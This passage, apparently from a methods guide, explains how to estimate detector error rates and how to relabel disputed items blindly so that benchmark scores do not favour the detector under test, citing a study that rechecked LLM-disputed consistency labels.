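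Measuring f that precisely takes many correct items. If a detector flags 10 out of 200 correct items, the Wilson interval for f runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. At a flag rate of 8.25%, the estimated error rate could then be anywhere from 8% to below zero, which is impossible. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction also fails when a detector flags nothing, because the estimate is then zero or negative however many errors there are.

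The correction also assumes that r and f stay the same in the new data, but r can fall if a better model makes subtler errors. Labelling a risk-weighted sample of the new data avoids this assumption.

### Relabelling disagreements without favouring the detector

When a detector disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. Rechecking only these disagreements favours the detector, because it can correct label mistakes that counted against the detector but leaves in place those that counted in its favour.

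The effect can be large for a detector such as D, which shares 20 of the annotators' mistakes. D disagrees with 17.5 labels, all on items that the annotators marked incorrect and D did not flag. Experts would keep 9 of these labels and change the other 8.5 to correct. D's F1 would then rise from 0.86 to 0.93, although its true F1 is 0.68. A perfect detector would score 0.78 on the revised labels, because experts would not review the 20 shared mistakes.

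In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) rechecked disputed labels in four sets of texts labelled for consistency with a source. When a group of language models disagreed with the original label, two experts reviewed the item without seeing either verdict. The researchers concluded that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong.

The largest share of label mistakes was in BEGIN, a set of dialogue replies. The models' answers differed from 34% of its labels, and experts judged the models correct in about three out of five of these cases. This raised the models' accuracy from about 66% to 87%. The review could not have lowered it, because experts checked only these cases. This design works well for finding label mistakes, though it probably undercounts them. It overstates the models' accuracy wherever they make the same mistake as the original annotators.

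Experts make mistakes too. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that relabelling can introduce new errors, and expects the ranking of methods to survive only if those errors are independent of the method under test. This is a reason to hide the detectors' verdicts from the experts. A fairer procedure has these steps:

1. Fix every detector's threshold and save its flags before the review starts.
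2. Select every item labelled incorrect, every item that any detector flagged, and a random sample of the rest. This includes all the disagreements, as well as the cases where a detector and a label may be wrong together.
3. Shuffle the items and hide the old labels, the flags, the risk scores and the reason for each item's selection.
4. Have two people label each item independently under one written standard, and a third settle their differences. Let them answer "can't tell", and decide in advance how to count those items.
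5. Replace the old label with the new one whether this helps or hurts a detector. Weight the randomly sampled items by their probability of selection, then score all the detectors again.
6. Publish the scores before and after the review, with the number of labels changed in each direction.

In the example with 1,000 items, rechecking the 73.5 items labelled incorrect would be enough to put the perfect detector ahead of D again, at 0.95 to 0.71. The random sample is for estimating how many errors both the annotators and the detectors missed. If a new detector is tested on the same data, its flags on items outside the review need the same blind check, or the revised labels will favour the detectors whose flags were checked in the first review.
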